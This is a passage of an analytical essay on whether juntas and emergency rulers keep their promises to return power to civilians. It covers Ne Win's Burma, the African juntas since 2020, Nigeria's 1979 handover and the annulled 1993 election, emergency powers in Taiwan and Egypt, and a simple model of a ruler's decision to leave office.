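In Burma (now Myanmar), General Ne Win kept his promise to leave power but took it back less than two years later. In September 1958, after the ruling party had split, Prime Minister U Nu feared that officers were about to seize power and agreed to let Ne Win, the army commander, form a caretaker government. Parliament elected Ne Win prime minister in October, and he promised to hold elections within six months. Bermeo codes the episode as a promissory coup, although the army pushed civilian leaders into inviting it to govern and never formally overthrew them.

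Ne Win missed his first deadline. Early in 1959 he told parliament that the country was not yet secure enough to vote, and parliament let him continue. His officers cleaned up Rangoon, moved squatters out of the capital, and ran government departments with some efficiency. Many voters resented the army's methods, and in the February 1960 election U Nu's faction won by a wide margin over the one that most officers preferred. In April Ne Win gave up the premiership and returned to his command.

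The army kept its promise to hand over power, about a year late, to a man it would not have chosen. But it left office without losing any of its strength. Its officers had spent eighteen months running a government, and some of them believed they had done it better than the politicians. On 2 March 1962, while U Nu was discussing greater autonomy with leaders of the country's ethnic minorities, Ne Win arrested him and abolished parliament.

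This time Ne Win did not promise an election. He announced a revolutionary council and a "Burmese Way to Socialism", set up a party of his own and banned all the others. He stayed in charge until 1988, and Burma did not hold another multiparty election until 1990, when the army ignored the result. A junta's record of keeping its word is some evidence that it will do so again, but Ne Win retook power just under 23 months after handing it back.

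### The juntas since 2020

Yekple and Mitkov count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, and Myanmar's army took power again in February 2021. The table covers eight countries and gives both dates where a junta changed its first promised date after talks with the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS).

| Country and coup | First promised end | What had happened by March 2026 |
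|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | February 2022 | A second coup in 2021; a presidential vote due in February 2024 never took place; in 2025 the junta's leader received a renewable five-year term without an election |
| Chad, April 2021 | October 2022 | Extended by two years; the transitional leader, Mahamat Déby, won the presidency in May 2024 |
| Guinea, September 2021 | 2025, then December 2024 | Date missed; a new constitution let the coup leader stand, and he won in December 2025 |
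| Sudan, October 2021 | July 2023 | War between the army and a paramilitary force from April 2023; no election |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | 2025, then July 2024 | A second coup in September 2022; in 2024 the junta extended its rule by five years |
| Niger, July 2023 | August 2026 at the latest | In March 2025 the junta's leader took a renewable five-year term |
| Gabon, August 2023 | August 2025 | The coup leader won an election in April 2025 with more than 90 per cent |
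| Myanmar, February 2021 | After a one-year emergency | Repeated extensions; the army's party won staged elections in December 2025 and January 2026 |

None of the eight juntas had completed a handover by March 2026. In Chad, Gabon, Guinea and Myanmar, the existing rulers held a vote and won it on their own terms, so those handovers were nominal. A ruler who has arranged to win can easily keep to a timetable, and Gabon's even held his election four months early. Before the vote, he had put loyalists in the offices that supervised the drafting of a new constitution, and he resigned from the army to stand as a civilian.

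All eight juntas announced a date or a maximum period for returning to elected government, so Yekple and Mitkov go too far when they write that today's coup leaders no longer bother to promise one. Several juntas made the promise weeks or months after the coup, often while bargaining with neighbouring states, so a researcher who read only their first statements might miss it. Juntas now abandon their dates more openly. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger each replaced a two- or three-year transition with a new five-year term, which is renewable in two of the three countries.

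The aid argument suggests one reason. In the 1990s, juntas that lost Western money had few other backers to turn to. When Mali's relations with France and ECOWAS broke down, its junta turned to Russia for fighters and weapons, and those of Burkina Faso and Niger later did much the same. All three countries left ECOWAS in January 2025. Yukawa and colleagues had already noticed that coup-makers cited democracy less often from the late 2000s, as foreign criticism of coups subsided. This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the three juntas were also fighting jihadist insurgencies that made a national vote difficult. However, they had used the same insurgencies to justify taking power, so continued failure against the rebels gave them a reason to stay.

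Guinea-Bissau's army made a similar promise after it seized power in November 2025, interrupting an election. It announced a one-year transition, so its rule is due to end in November 2026.

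## Nigeria's two handover programmes: kept in 1979, annulled in 1993

Nigeria's army ran two long handover programmes within twenty years, and some of the same officers took part in both. Comparing the two programmes avoids a weakness of the cross-country counts, which group together armies that had little in common.

Nigeria's army first took power in January 1966, a little over five years after independence from Britain. From 1967 to 1970 it fought a civil war to stop the mainly Igbo south-east from seceding. The Igbo are one of the country's three largest peoples, along with the Hausa-Fulani of the north and the Yoruba of the south-west. Politicians in each region had long feared that the others would dominate the federal government.

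### Gowon withdraws a date

General Yakubu Gowon, who led the winning side in the war, promised on 1 October 1970 to restore civilian government in 1976. He also set nine tasks that the government had to complete first. According to the newspaper Leadership, these included a census, a new constitution and the "eradication of corruption", which was as open-ended a condition as "political maturity".

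Exactly four years later, Gowon withdrew the date. In *October 1, 1974 Independence Day Speech by Yakubu Gowon*, he called 1976 "unrealistic" and said that keeping to it would betray the country's trust. His main evidence was that politicians had begun quarrelling along regional lines despite a ban on politics, which he said showed that they had "not learnt any lesson" from the past. Politicians who expected an election within two years were bound to start looking for supporters, and Gowon treated this as proof that they were not ready for one, though some of the quarrelling may well have been dangerous.

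Gowon set no new date. In the same speech he announced a development plan running to 1980, with ₦20 billion of public investment, about nine times what Nigeria's governments had spent on development projects since 1970. Oil prices had recently quadrupled, so he would have left office just as the oil money came in.

On 29 July 1975, while Gowon was at a summit in Uganda, other officers overthrew him and made Brigadier Murtala Muhammed head of state. Muhammed complained in *Brigadier Murtala Muhammed's First Address as the New Head of State* that Nigeria had been "left to drift" and that government had stopped being a collective affair after the war. The withdrawn handover date was therefore one grievance among several, and the coup does not prove that postponement alone brought Gowon down. Still, the new rulers began reviewing the political programme within two days. Othman and Williams (1999)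 conclude in *Politics, Power and Democracy in Nigeria* that the country's military regimes "risk losing power when they renege on these promises".

### Murtala's timetable and Obasanjo's handover

In October 1975 Murtala announced a five-stage programme ending in October 1979, and said the officers would certainly not stay beyond that date. The table is based on *The Management of Transition to Civil Rule by the Military in Nigeria*, a legal history of the country's transition programmes.

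| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New states | First steps complete by April 1976 | The junta created seven in February 1976, making nineteen |
| Draft constitution | September 1976 | The drafting committee finished on time |
| Local elections without parties | Once the new states had settled | December 1976 |
| Constituent assembly | October 1978 | It sat from October 1977 to June 1978 |
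| End of the ban on parties | October 1978 | 21 September 1978 |
| State and federal elections | Within the following year | July and August 1979 |
| Transfer of power | October 1979 | 1 October 1979 |

Each step had its own date, so Nigerians could have spotted a delay as early as 1976, three years before the army was due to leave.

On 13 February 1976, a group of officers under Lieutenant Colonel Bukar Dimka killed Murtala, who had launched the programme, in a failed coup. According to Country Studies, a handbook from the US Library of Congress, the plotters objected to plans to shrink the army and claimed that the government was "going communist". Murtala's deputy, General Olusegun Obasanjo, succeeded him and kept the handover date.

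Several things probably helped the programme to survive. The junta's ruling council had approved it collectively, so it did not belong to Murtala alone. The plotters had not been fighting over the handover, and the committee drafting the constitution was already at work. The government also published evidence that the plotters had been in touch with Gowon. After that, Obasanjo could hardly drop the timetable without looking like Gowon, whom his colleagues had removed for letting the country drift. Public grief gave him another reason to continue. In *October 1, 1976 Independence Day Speech by Olusegun Obasanjo*, he said a stronger and more united nation would be the best tribute to Murtala.

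The officers kept a good deal of control over the process. They nominated some members of the constituent assembly and appointed its chairman, because Obasanjo thought members would treat an elected chairman as the next president. They made 17 changes to the constitution the assembly sent them, including one that stopped the courts from reviewing anything military governments had done since 1966. But the decree that set up the electoral commission freed it from anyone's "direction or control", though the junta still chose the election dates. Nineteen political associations applied to become parties, and the commission registered five. Politicians from before 1966 led most of the five, and the officers let them compete.

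The question of what counted as two-thirds of nineteen states nearly upset the timetable after the presidential election of August 1979. To win, a candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in at least two-thirds of the states. Two-thirds of nineteen is 12⅔, and the commission had said in December 1978 that this meant thirteen states. Shehu Shagari, a northerner, won the most votes and passed a quarter in twelve states, but he had only about 19 per cent in Kano, his next best state.

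The commission declared him elected anyway. It decided that he needed a quarter of the votes in twelve states and a quarter of two-thirds of the votes, or 16.7 per cent, in the thirteenth, Kano. He had that share. Without this reading, an electoral college of legislators would have chosen the president. The runner-up, the Yoruba politician Obafemi Awolowo, went to court, and on 26 September a majority of the Supreme Court upheld the result.

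Three of the five candidates had jointly asked the army to annul the election. Obasanjo could have cited their request, the disputed result and the pending court case as reasons to stay, but he handed over to Shagari on 1 October. The decision would be even more impressive if the officers had disliked the winner. Many of Awolowo's supporters believed that the junta preferred Shagari, and they had good reason to be suspicious because the meaning of the rule was changed after the votes were in. Nobody can know whether the army would have accepted Awolowo.

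### Babangida and the moving date

Civilian government lasted four years and three months. After badly flawed elections in 1983, the army overthrew Shagari on 31 December and installed Major-General Muhammadu Buhari, who had been a minister under Obasanjo. Buhari did not promise a handover. When journalists asked him about one in 1984, he said the ruling council had not considered the question.

General Ibrahim Babangida overthrew Buhari in August 1985 and promised to restore civilian rule. He had taken part in the coup against Gowon, who had postponed a handover, and had sat on the ruling council that handed over on time in 1979.

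| Date set for the handover | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1990 | A decree of July 1987 moved it to late 1992 |
| 1 October 1992 | The government added three months |
| 2 January 1993 | In November 1992 Babangida moved it to 27 August 1993 |
| 27 August 1993 | He annulled the election in June and left on 26 August without an elected successor |

Othman and Williams count three postponements. Human Rights Watch's *Democracy Derailed* (1993) treats the annulment as a fourth.

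Babangida had a reasonable argument for the first postponement. He thought the previous transition had been too abrupt, and the civilian government it produced had collapsed within five years. But a majority of the commission he appointed to advise him had recommended a handover in 1990. When a news magazine published the commission's report, the government banned the magazine for six months, so Nigerians could not properly debate the choice.

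The longer programme also gave Babangida more opportunities to intervene. Two basic laws had regulated the transition of the 1970s, whereas he issued 57 decrees with 1,174 sections between 1986 and 1992. The new electoral commission had to obey government directives. In 1989 it recommended six political associations for registration, but the junta rejected them all and created two parties, the Social Democratic Party, "a little to the left", and the National Republican Convention, "a little to the right". The government wrote their platforms, chose their symbols and paid for their offices.

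Babangida also banned large groups of people from standing, including most of those who had held political office under earlier civilian governments. He said the army had not chosen its successors: "We have only decided on those who will not." The ban covered military rulers too, including himself. Since he could not stay in power by winning an election, as coup leaders elsewhere have done, he could stay only if the election failed to produce a president.

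In 1992 the two parties twice tried to choose presidential candidates, and both attempts ended in widespread allegations of cheating. The government cancelled the results, replaced the parties' leaders with caretakers and disqualified all the candidates, including Shehu Yar'Adua, Obasanjo's former deputy, who had been close to winning the Social Democratic nomination. The allegations were credible, but the government punished honest and dishonest candidates alike and delayed the handover by another eight months.

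### The election of 12 June 1993

The parties then nominated two wealthy businessmen whom many Nigerians considered close to the army. Moshood Abiola of the Social Democratic Party was a Yoruba Muslim and a well-known philanthropist. Bashir Tofa of the National Republican Convention came from Kano in the north.

Two days before the vote, the Association for a Better Nigeria, a group that wanted Babangida to stay in power, persuaded a court in the capital, Abuja, to forbid the election. The government went ahead, citing its own decree that courts had no power over the election date. More than 30 per cent of registered voters took part, and monitors reported that the voting was largely fair and orderly. The military's own spokesman praised the election (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

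On 14 June the electoral commission posted results from fifteen states, with Abiola well ahead. The Association for a Better Nigeria then won another court order in Abuja, this time forbidding further announcements, and the commission obeyed. On 18 June an opposition group, the Campaign for Democracy, published the full count. Abiola had 58.4 per cent to Tofa's 41.6 and had won nineteen of the thirty states, including Kano.

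The government annulled the election on 23 June, saying at first that conflicting court rulings were bringing the judges into ridicule. This was hard to believe, because less than two weeks earlier the regime had told the courts to keep out of the matter. In July the man who had filed the lawsuits confessed at a press conference that the government had secretly organised them to prolong military rule.

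Babangida gave more reasons in a broadcast, which TheCable reprints in full as *‘There was a huge array of electoral malpractices’*. He alleged that the candidates had spent over ₦2.1 billion, that officials had taken bribes, and that both candidates had business interests that conflicted with the government's. Some of this may have been true, since money did play a large part in Nigerian politics. But he also conceded that people generally considered the vote "free, fair and peaceful", and said that the ruling council had known about the money and the conflicts of interest before polling day. The council could have acted on that knowledge earlier, and the most important thing it had learned since was who had won.

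In the same speech Babangida promised a new election with new rules and lifted the bans on nearly all the experienced politicians he had excluded for years to make a clean break with the past. The accompanying decrees barred both Abiola and Tofa, according to a complaint published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute. Both men were newcomers his own system had produced.

Protests followed, and the Campaign for Democracy estimated that security forces killed more than a hundred demonstrators. At least thirty senior officers said they would retire. Obasanjo, Buhari and ten other former generals demanded that the government end at once. Babangida proposed an unelected civilian government, then a new election, then an unelected government again. He resigned on 26 August, one day before his last deadline, and left an interim government under Ernest Shonekan, an unelected businessman.

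That government lasted less than three months. On 10 November a Lagos court ruled that the government had no legal basis, because Babangida had signed the decree ending his own rule before he signed the one creating it. A week later the defence minister, General Sani Abacha, removed Shonekan and took power.

### What Babangida's memoir concedes

In *A Journey in Service*, published in February 2025, Babangida wrote that there was "no doubt" Abiola had won. He put the count at about 8.1 million votes for Abiola and 5.8 million for Tofa, which is slightly below the commonly cited totals but gives Abiola about the same share. He also accepted that Abiola had won at least a third of the vote in 28 states, counting Abuja, when the law required only 20.

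He was less willing to accept responsibility. He wrote that he was away in Katsina on 23 June when his deputy's press secretary announced the annulment without his permission, and BusinessDay reports that he blamed forces led by Abacha. Yet Leadership reports that he also maintained the annulment was in the national interest, and Channels TV's *Babangida Makes U-Turn 32 Years After* reports that he said he would act differently if he had to do it again.

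Abacha died in 1998 and cannot respond to the memoir. He had a motive and benefited more than anyone else from what followed. But Babangida defended the annulment on national radio and television within days, issued the decrees that gave it legal force, and governed for two more months without restoring the result. At best, the memoir describes a ruler who could no longer make his colleagues accept the election he had promised and chose to go along with them.

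### Why one programme ended in a handover

The leaders' personalities do not seem to settle why one handover was kept and the other annulled. Many Nigerians concluded that Babangida had never meant to leave, and in a confidential memorandum soon after taking power he wrote that the political programme "must enable the present government to survive". But the memorandum is ambiguous, because any government has to survive long enough to finish its programme. Obasanjo left on time in 1979, but in 2006, when he was near the end of his second term as an elected president, his supporters tried to change the constitution so that he could run for a third. The Senate stopped them. Obasanjo may have behaved differently once he had a party and a civilian following of his own.

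Oil money gave every Nigerian ruler a reason to stay, but their decisions did not track the amount. Gowon postponed the handover during an oil boom. Obasanjo left in 1979 while the oil price was rising steeply, and Babangida stayed through years when oil was mostly cheap. Control over the money probably mattered more than the total. In 1994 an official inquiry under the economist Pius Okigbo reported that $12.4 billion in oil revenue had passed through special accounts outside the normal budget since 1988. Abacha, who had commissioned the inquiry, was hardly neutral, but spending on that scale would have given the officers involved a strong interest in who ruled next.

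That interest overlaps with the fear of prosecution. Before they left, the officers of 1979 wrote protection for their past decrees and actions into the constitution. Babangida's junta also had final control over its constitution and could have done the same, so the lack of a legal guarantee cannot explain the annulment. Officers might still have doubted that a popular president would respect such a clause, especially one who owned newspapers and knew their business dealings. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

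Many Yoruba believed that northern officers had annulled the election to keep a Yoruba out of the presidency. Othman and Williams reject this reading. Abiola had carried Tofa's home state, and the Sultan of Sokoto, the spiritual leader of Nigeria's Muslims, called for him to take office. Shonekan, whom Babangida put in charge in August, was also Yoruba. These facts count against a general northern refusal, but they don't show that every powerful officer would have accepted Abiola. Shonekan had not been elected and commanded no soldiers, so an officer who feared a strong southern president could easily tolerate him. The 1979 handover doesn't test this explanation because the winner then was a northerner.

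The way power was shared among the officers fits the record somewhat better. Obasanjo governed with colleagues who had just removed one ruler for failing to consult them, and as a southerner in an army whose leading officers were mostly northern, he had little chance of staying on alone. Babangida had far more freedom. *Transition as Democratic Regression* summarises the political scientist Peter Lewis's view that civilian institutions and ties within the army had limited personal rule in Nigeria until Babangida removed those restraints. The officers were divided in both periods, and a failed coup in 1976 killed the head of state, but in the 1970s their disputes did not extend to whether the military should leave power.

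Civilian politicians also made the annulment easier. In July 1993 the chairman of Abiola's own party agreed to drop Abiola's claim in return for the party keeping its governors and legislators, and reversed himself only after an outcry. Abacha later brought leading members of both parties into his government. Othman and Williams argue that Nigerian politicians liked democracy less than they liked holding office. The fact that losing candidates asked the army to cancel the 1979 result supports this view.

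### Reading repeated date changes

Nigerians who had watched the date move were right to doubt Babangida, but the later changes were stronger evidence against him than the first. He announced the first more than three years before the original deadline and gave a reason an honest reformer might have given. He announced the last rescheduling less than two months before power was due to change hands, after disqualifying every candidate. He annulled the election after the votes had been counted. As each deadline approached, he knew more about who would replace him, and it became harder to believe he was postponing for the country's benefit.

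Babangida's growing control over the contest was another warning. Printing ballots or finishing a census may take more time, but neither requires a government to create the only legal parties or disqualify all the candidates. Obasanjo's government, which did hand over power, was also repressive. It banned a dozen union leaders from union work for life, and outlawed the national students' union after police killed a student at a protest. Moving dates and changing rules were therefore a much better guide to whether the army would leave than restrictions on civil liberties were.

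Abacha announced a new programme in October 1995, with a handover on 1 October 1998. By April 1998 all five legal parties had adopted him as their presidential candidate, so he was on course to hand over on schedule but in name only, as happened in Gabon in 2025. He died that June. Abiola, whom Abacha had imprisoned in 1994 for claiming the presidency, died in custody a month later.

Abacha's successor, General Abdulsalami Abubakar, promised a handover within a year and transferred power to an elected president on 29 May 1999. Observers reported serious fraud in the election. Both candidates were Yoruba, partly because politicians wanted to make amends to the south-west for the 1993 annulment. The winner was Obasanjo, a retired general whom many officers trusted and whom Abacha had imprisoned.

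## Emergency powers as a way of postponing the handover

Babangida had to explain himself each time he postponed the handover date. A ruler with emergency powers can stay without setting a new date, because an emergency can suspend the clause that would have ended his rule, such as a term limit or a requirement to hold an election in a certain year. The clause applies again once the danger has passed. If the ruler also decides when it has passed, he controls when his own rule ends, and he may say the danger continues after everyone else thinks it is over.

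### Rome's dictators and Schmitt's distinction

The Roman republic had an office designed to limit this risk. When a war or a riot was too much for the two consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, one of them named a dictator, usually on the senate's advice. The dictator could give orders to both consuls, but he could not appoint himself, he held office for six months at most, and custom required him to resign sooner if he finished his task. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and gave up the office after about two weeks. The historians who tell it wrote some four centuries later and may have embellished it, but the republic certainly used the office many times. Some dictators' only job was to hold elections while the consuls were away at war, so the emergency office helped one set of magistrates hand over to the next.

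Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war, but without the old time limit. His task was to put the republic in order, and only he could declare it finished. He did eventually resign. Julius Caesar took the dictatorship for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later, shortly before senators murdered him.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt drew on this history in *Dictatorship* (1921). He used the term "commissarial" for a dictator who is commissioned by an existing authority and suspends parts of a constitution to save it. A "sovereign" dictator, in his terms, sets the old constitution aside and rules in the people's name until there is a new one. Schmitt classed the dictatorship of the proletariat as sovereign.

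The distinction depends on the dictator's aim, which his subjects can't observe, and in the meantime they may lose the same rights under either kind of dictator. A year later Schmitt wrote that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. This definition comes closer to the practical difficulty, because a man commissioned to defend a constitution can keep it suspended for as long as he alone judges the danger. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and wrote legal defences of Hitler's rule.

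### The Temporary Provisions in China and Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek's emergency was commissarial in form. Under the 1947 constitution, he needed the legislature's approval to declare martial law. He could issue emergency orders only while it was in recess, and only for natural disasters, epidemics or economic crises, not for civil war.

*1948年《動員戡亂時期臨時條款》的醞釀與制定* (Wang, 2025), which draws on officials' diaries and party archives, shows that Chiang was looking for a way around these limits from early 1948. At the end of March he was urging Hu Shi, who had criticized tutelage years before, to run for president in his place, complaining that the office had no real power. In the same days he was editing a draft that would let the president issue orders without following legal procedure, though his legal advisers toned it down.

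The Temporary Provisions that the National Assembly passed that April therefore contained real checks. The cabinet had to approve every emergency measure, and the legislature could change or repeal any measure or ask the president to declare the emergency over. The president also had to reconvene the Assembly by 25 December 1950 to decide whether to extend or abolish the provisions, though the powers would not lapse automatically. Chiang had set that date a year later than some delegates proposed. Within weeks the jurist Lou Bangyan, whom Wang quotes, warned that such checks might matter little in practice. He pointed to Weimar Germany, whose presidents had governed by emergency decree before Hitler took power.

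By December 1950 the government had fled to Taiwan, and Chiang did not call the session. The National Assembly next met in 1954 and kept the provisions in force. In 1960 it rewrote them. The new version no longer mentioned the legislature's right to ask for an end to the emergency, and only the president could declare it over. It also exempted him from the limit of two six-year terms, which would have required Chiang to leave office that May.

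Such a change needed two-thirds of all delegates to attend and three-quarters of those present to agree. The Assembly officially had 3,045 seats, so at least 2,030 delegates had to attend, but only 1,574 remained, according to Taiwan Today. Taiwan Review's *Problems of Constitutional amendment* (1960) reported with approval that in February 1960 the Grand Justices, Taiwan's constitutional court, ruled that the total should include only delegates "able to answer summons". That cut the quorum to 1,050 and the minimum number of votes needed to change the constitution from 1,523 to 788.

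Presidents seldom used the power to issue emergency orders. Wang lists eleven between 1948 and 1988, only four of them after the move to Taiwan. One dealt with a flood, and another came in December 1978, when the United States announced that it would recognise Beijing. Chiang's son Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, used it to call off a national election a week before polling day, and Taiwan did not hold the election until 1980.

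The government relied on martial law for day-to-day repression. The provincial governor had imposed it in May 1949. It let military courts try civilians, and the government used it to ban new parties and strikes. Chiang Ching-kuo lifted it in July 1987, after the Kuomintang had decided to allow competition, but the Temporary Provisions stayed in force for almost four more years.

### Legislators whom nobody could replace

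The legislators elected in 1948 had three-year terms, which ran out in May 1951. The president and the legislature agreed three times to extend them by a year. In January 1954 the cabinet asked the Grand Justices for a more lasting extension. In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 31* (1954), the justices held that a "severe calamity" had made new elections impossible, and that members should keep their powers until their successors had been chosen and had met. The National Assembly did not need a ruling, because under the constitution its term ended only when the next Assembly convened.

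The obstacle to choosing successors was the government's claim to govern all of China. The constitution allotted seats to provinces and counties across the country, so a lawful general election required voting in places the Communists controlled. An election in Taiwan could fill only Taiwan's eight seats in the 760-member legislature. Replacing the other members with people elected on the island would have conceded that the government represented only Taiwan. That would have weakened its claim to China's seat at the United Nations and its excuse for giving the island's people so little say.

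The people who had to wait for the mainland to be recovered could not recover it themselves, just as Soviet citizens could not end Stalin's "capitalist encirclement". In effect, Communist control of the mainland protected the seats of the Kuomintang's legislators.

As members died, the government had to make exceptions. It held by-elections in Taiwan in 1969, and amendments in 1972 added seats that the island's voters filled at regular intervals. The members from 1947 and 1948 stayed on alongside the new ones. Under the amended provisions, elections for the mainland's seats would follow "one by one, as each area is recovered". Taiwan already held local elections, so the government could have organised a vote all along.

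On 21 June 1990, three months after large student protests in Taipei, the Grand Justices revisited their predecessors' 1954 ruling. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990) held that the ruling was never intended to let national representatives serve indefinitely. Those who had never faced re-election had to leave office by 31 December 1991, and those who could not do the work or often failed to do it had to leave at once. The justices also told the government to include some seats representing the nation at large in the new elections. This let the Kuomintang keep its claim to represent China. At a seminar reported in Taiwan Review's *Determined Steps Toward Constitutional Reform* (1991), the party official Cheng Hsin-hsiung said the president would still "represent all of China".

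The Communists still governed the mainland in 1990, as they had in 1954. The justices had found that an election could go ahead anyway, and the constitution had not prevented an earlier court or government from proposing the same solution. President Lee Teng-hui ended the period of Communist rebellion on 1 May 1991.

Taiwan was in real danger for much of this time, especially in the 1950s, when Communist forces shelled islands that Chiang's army held. A national vote would have been hard to hold in 1950, when an invasion was expected. But the danger continued after emergency rule ended. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan shortly before the presidential election of March 1996, and the vote still took place on schedule.

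### Egypt's routine renewals

Egypt's emergency did not block elections in this way, but it helped Hosni Mubarak decide who could compete in them. He never promised a handover, so his was not a tutelary regime, but he kept describing the emergency as temporary.

Egypt's state of emergency began on 6 October 1981, when Islamist militants in the army assassinated President Anwar Sadat. The emergency law let the police detain people without charge, restrict meetings and send civilians to special courts. The constitution required parliament to approve each extension and limit its length. Parliament approved every one, at first for a year at a time and later for two or three. In the 1990s the government could cite an insurgency, in which militants killed 58 foreign tourists at Luxor in 1997. The insurgency had largely ended by the following decade, but parliament kept renewing the emergency.

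In his 2005 election campaign Mubarak promised to replace the state of emergency with an anti-terrorism law. In 2010 his government asked for two more years, saying it would use the powers only against terrorism and drug trafficking. Mass protests forced him out in February 2011, but the generals who took over kept the emergency in place until it expired on 31 May 2012, between the two rounds of a presidential election.

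### What the statistics can and cannot separate

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) used data on 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The increase is relative, so if five democracies in a hundred would otherwise erode in a given year, about eight would under an emergency.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), the revised version of the paper, describes emergencies as "ideal tools" for eroding democratic institutions under a show of legality. The first version's comparison with a fever is more cautious, and probably fairer to the evidence. A fever can harm a patient, but so does the infection behind it. Similarly, a war or an economic collapse may lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage its democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans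 to dismantle democracy also has more reason to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for wars and recessions, but they have no good measure of leaders' intentions.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorist attacks might weaken democracies, one of which is emergency powers. The essay tentatively gives more weight to the other two, the growth of the repressive state and the damage that terrorism does to democratic politics. If that is right, some countries would have become less democratic after an attack even without a state of emergency. The 59 per cent figure also comes from democracies, so it cannot be applied directly to a regime like Chiang's.

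About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined whether these help governments cope with natural disasters, and found that more people died where the provisions gave the executive more advantages. One would expect fewer deaths if governments used the extra powers mainly to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The result on deaths, though, has a similar weakness to the one on democratic decline, because a country with weak administration might both give its executive sweeping powers and handle floods badly.

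Governments usually follow their written rules when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) finds that 115 of the 853 declarations in its dataset, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful, and that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. But lawful emergency powers can still postpone a handover. Egypt's parliament voted to renew its state of emergency, and a court allowed Taiwan's old legislators to stay in office for more than three decades.

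### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the vote needed to renew emergency powers, so that renewals would not become routine. The executive could act alone for a week or so. It would then need a majority in the legislature to continue for two months, 60 per cent for the next two, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every later renewal. The table applies these thresholds to the full membership of a 350-seat chamber, the size of Spain's Congress of Deputies.

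| Period | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | More than half | 176 | 175 |
| Next two months | 60% | 210 | 141 |
| Next two months | 70% | 245 | 106 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 280 | 71 |

A government with 200 seats could win the first vote alone. It would then need ten opposition votes, then 45, then 80, and it would have to persuade people who hoped to replace it that the danger was still serious.

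Spain's votes during the Covid-19 epidemic give a rough idea of the effect. Congress renewed the national emergency every fifteen days by simple majority. On 25 March 2020, 321 members voted in favour, but by 20 May support had fallen to 177. The emergency ended on 21 June. Under Ackerman's plan, that May renewal would have needed 210 votes and would have failed by 33, unless some members had voted differently knowing how much their votes counted. The plan's drawback is that a minority can end measures that most legislators still think necessary, and in this case the epidemic was not over.

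A more basic objection is that a legislature controlled by the ruler would meet any threshold. In the Egyptian election of late 2010, amid widespread fraud and after the main opposition groups had withdrawn, Mubarak's party won more than 80 per cent of the elected seats. It could have renewed the emergency indefinitely even under Ackerman's strictest rule. Taiwan's Assembly also had a demanding supermajority rule, but the court weakened it by changing how the total membership was counted.

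Rulers can also get around a time limit by declaring a new emergency when the old one expires. Egypt's 2014 constitution limited an emergency to three months, with one extension of three months if two-thirds of parliament agreed. From 2017 to 2021, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi repeatedly let an emergency expire after six months and declared a new one soon afterwards. A government can also avoid the limits by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly for a second extension, which Ackerman cited as a partial precedent for rising majorities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead used a disaster statute that let a minister extend the measures month by month, and it kept them for two years. Rising majorities may still slow down an elected government that faces a real opposition, but they offer little protection under a regime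 that chooses its own legislators.

### Emergencies that ended

Many emergencies, including some long ones, keep nobody in power. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a twelve-day emergency and then extended it repeatedly for almost two years. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* treats this as a failure of constitutional design, partly because some of the powers then passed into ordinary law. That is a fair complaint about civil liberties, but France held its 2017 presidential election during the emergency, and the new president took office on time. Whether an emergency cancels elections matters more to a handover than how long it lasts.

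In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demanded it. Within hours, 190 of the 300 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and he complied before dawn. Taiwan's legislature, by contrast, could only ask for emergency rule to end, and it lost that right in 1960.

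Britain postponed elections during the Second World War. An election was due by the end of 1940, but Parliament passed an act each year from 1940 to 1944 to extend its own term by a year, much as Chiang's government first did for its legislators in 1951. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Winston Churchill suggested keeping his coalition together until Japan was beaten. His Labour partners refused to commit for that long. Churchill called an election for July, while the war in Asia continued, and resigned the day the results showed he had lost.

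## What rulers stand to lose by leaving, and the terms on which they go

Churchill lost little in 1945 besides his office. He kept his seat in Parliament, led the opposition and became prime minister again in 1951. A ruler who has jailed and killed his opponents cannot count on being treated as well once the opposition governs. He may have meant his promise to leave when he made it and still find, when the time comes, that he could be imprisoned if he keeps it.

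### The ruler's calculation

Suppose a ruler cares only about what happens to him. If he stays, someone may overthrow him, and if he leaves, his successors may prosecute him. He will leave when

L − pP > (1 − q)S − qO

The left side is the value of leaving. L is what life out of office is worth to the ruler, P is what he would lose if prosecuted, and p is the chance of prosecution. The right side is the value of trying to stay. S is what remaining in power is worth to him, O is what he would lose if overthrown, and q is the chance of overthrow.

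In an invented example, keeping power is worth 100 to a ruler, being overthrown is worth −200, and leaving is worth 20, less 100 if he is prosecuted. If he puts the chance of prosecution at 50 per cent, leaving is worth 20 − 50 = −30. Trying to stay is worth 100 − 300q, where q is his estimate of the chance of overthrow, so he leaves only if q is above 43 per cent. An amnesty that cuts the chance of prosecution to 10 per cent raises the value of leaving to 10, and he then leaves if q is above 30 per cent.

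An amnesty is one kind of exit guarantee, meaning a protection that makes leaving office safer for rulers. The table also includes an amnesty that the next government has an even chance of repealing, and a reliable amnesty combined with a post, such as command of the army, worth another 30 to the ruler.

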